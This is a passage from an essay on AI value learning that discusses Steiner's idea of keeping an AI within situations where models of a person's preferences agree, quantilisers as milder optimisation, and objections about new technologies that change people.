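As a remedy, Steiner proposes that an AI system stay within the domain of validity of people's preferences. Newton's laws, for example, have a domain of validity because they are accurate only at speeds well below that of light. For preferences, Steiner suggests defining the domain as the situations in which different reasonable models of a person broadly agree about what that person wants. Situations in which the models disagree about the person's preferences would be outside the domain, even if the models predicted the same behaviour everywhere.

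This gives a learner a reason for caution without first having to find the correct model. A system can compare ten models with each other, but it can't compare them with true values that nobody knows. Steiner also thinks a learner loses little by staying where the models agree, because he doesn't believe that a wonderful world lies hidden in the strange situations where they disagree. He thinks the idea of a person's preferences breaks down there, and that an AI system could push people into such situations by what it does to them as well as by what it learns about them.

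Another way to stay close to familiar situations is to optimise less. A quantiliser, for example, might choose at random from the best 1 per cent of the plans that people would ordinarily consider. If one ordinary plan in a million is a disaster that the system wrongly rates as a success, the chance of choosing a disaster is at most one in 10,000. But over 1,000 such choices, the chance of at least one disaster could be nearly 10 per cent. The system would also be unlikely to solve a problem that requires a much better plan than people would ordinarily consider.

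In the discussion of *Goodhart*, a commenter raised the more general problem that sometimes every option is unfamiliar. The future will differ from the past, especially if people want AI systems to invent new technologies. When the aeroplane arrived, for instance, American lawmakers could not leave landowners' situation unchanged, because allowing flights over their land and banning them were both new. In such cases, people trust their own future judgement. The commenter suggested that people might trust an AI system for similar reasons if it thought in a human-like way.

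Steiner replied that he wouldn't trust even his own judgement in situations that someone had chosen to make it fail. He would want a trustworthy system to look at those situations and decide not to enter them. The commenter agreed about those situations. But Steiner's reply doesn't cover an invention that changes everybody's options without anyone intending to confuse them.

Steiner can answer part of the objection by defining the domain as the situations where models agree, rather than the familiar ones. A new vaccine with no side effects would be unfamiliar, but nearly every reasonable model of a woman would predict that she prefers it to the disease. A system that acted only where the models agreed could still invent the vaccine. It could also improve its models if it checked whether the new ones agreed with the old ones about what she wanted.

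The objection is much stronger for technologies that change people. Suppose someone invents a pill that permanently removes the taste for crisps. Taking it counts as a gain in self-control under one model of the woman and as the loss of a pleasure under another. The models also differ on whether to keep the pill from her, so an assistant that has to choose has no option on which they agree and needs a rule for resolving the difference. If she has never thought about such a pill, that rule can't come from her existing preferences.
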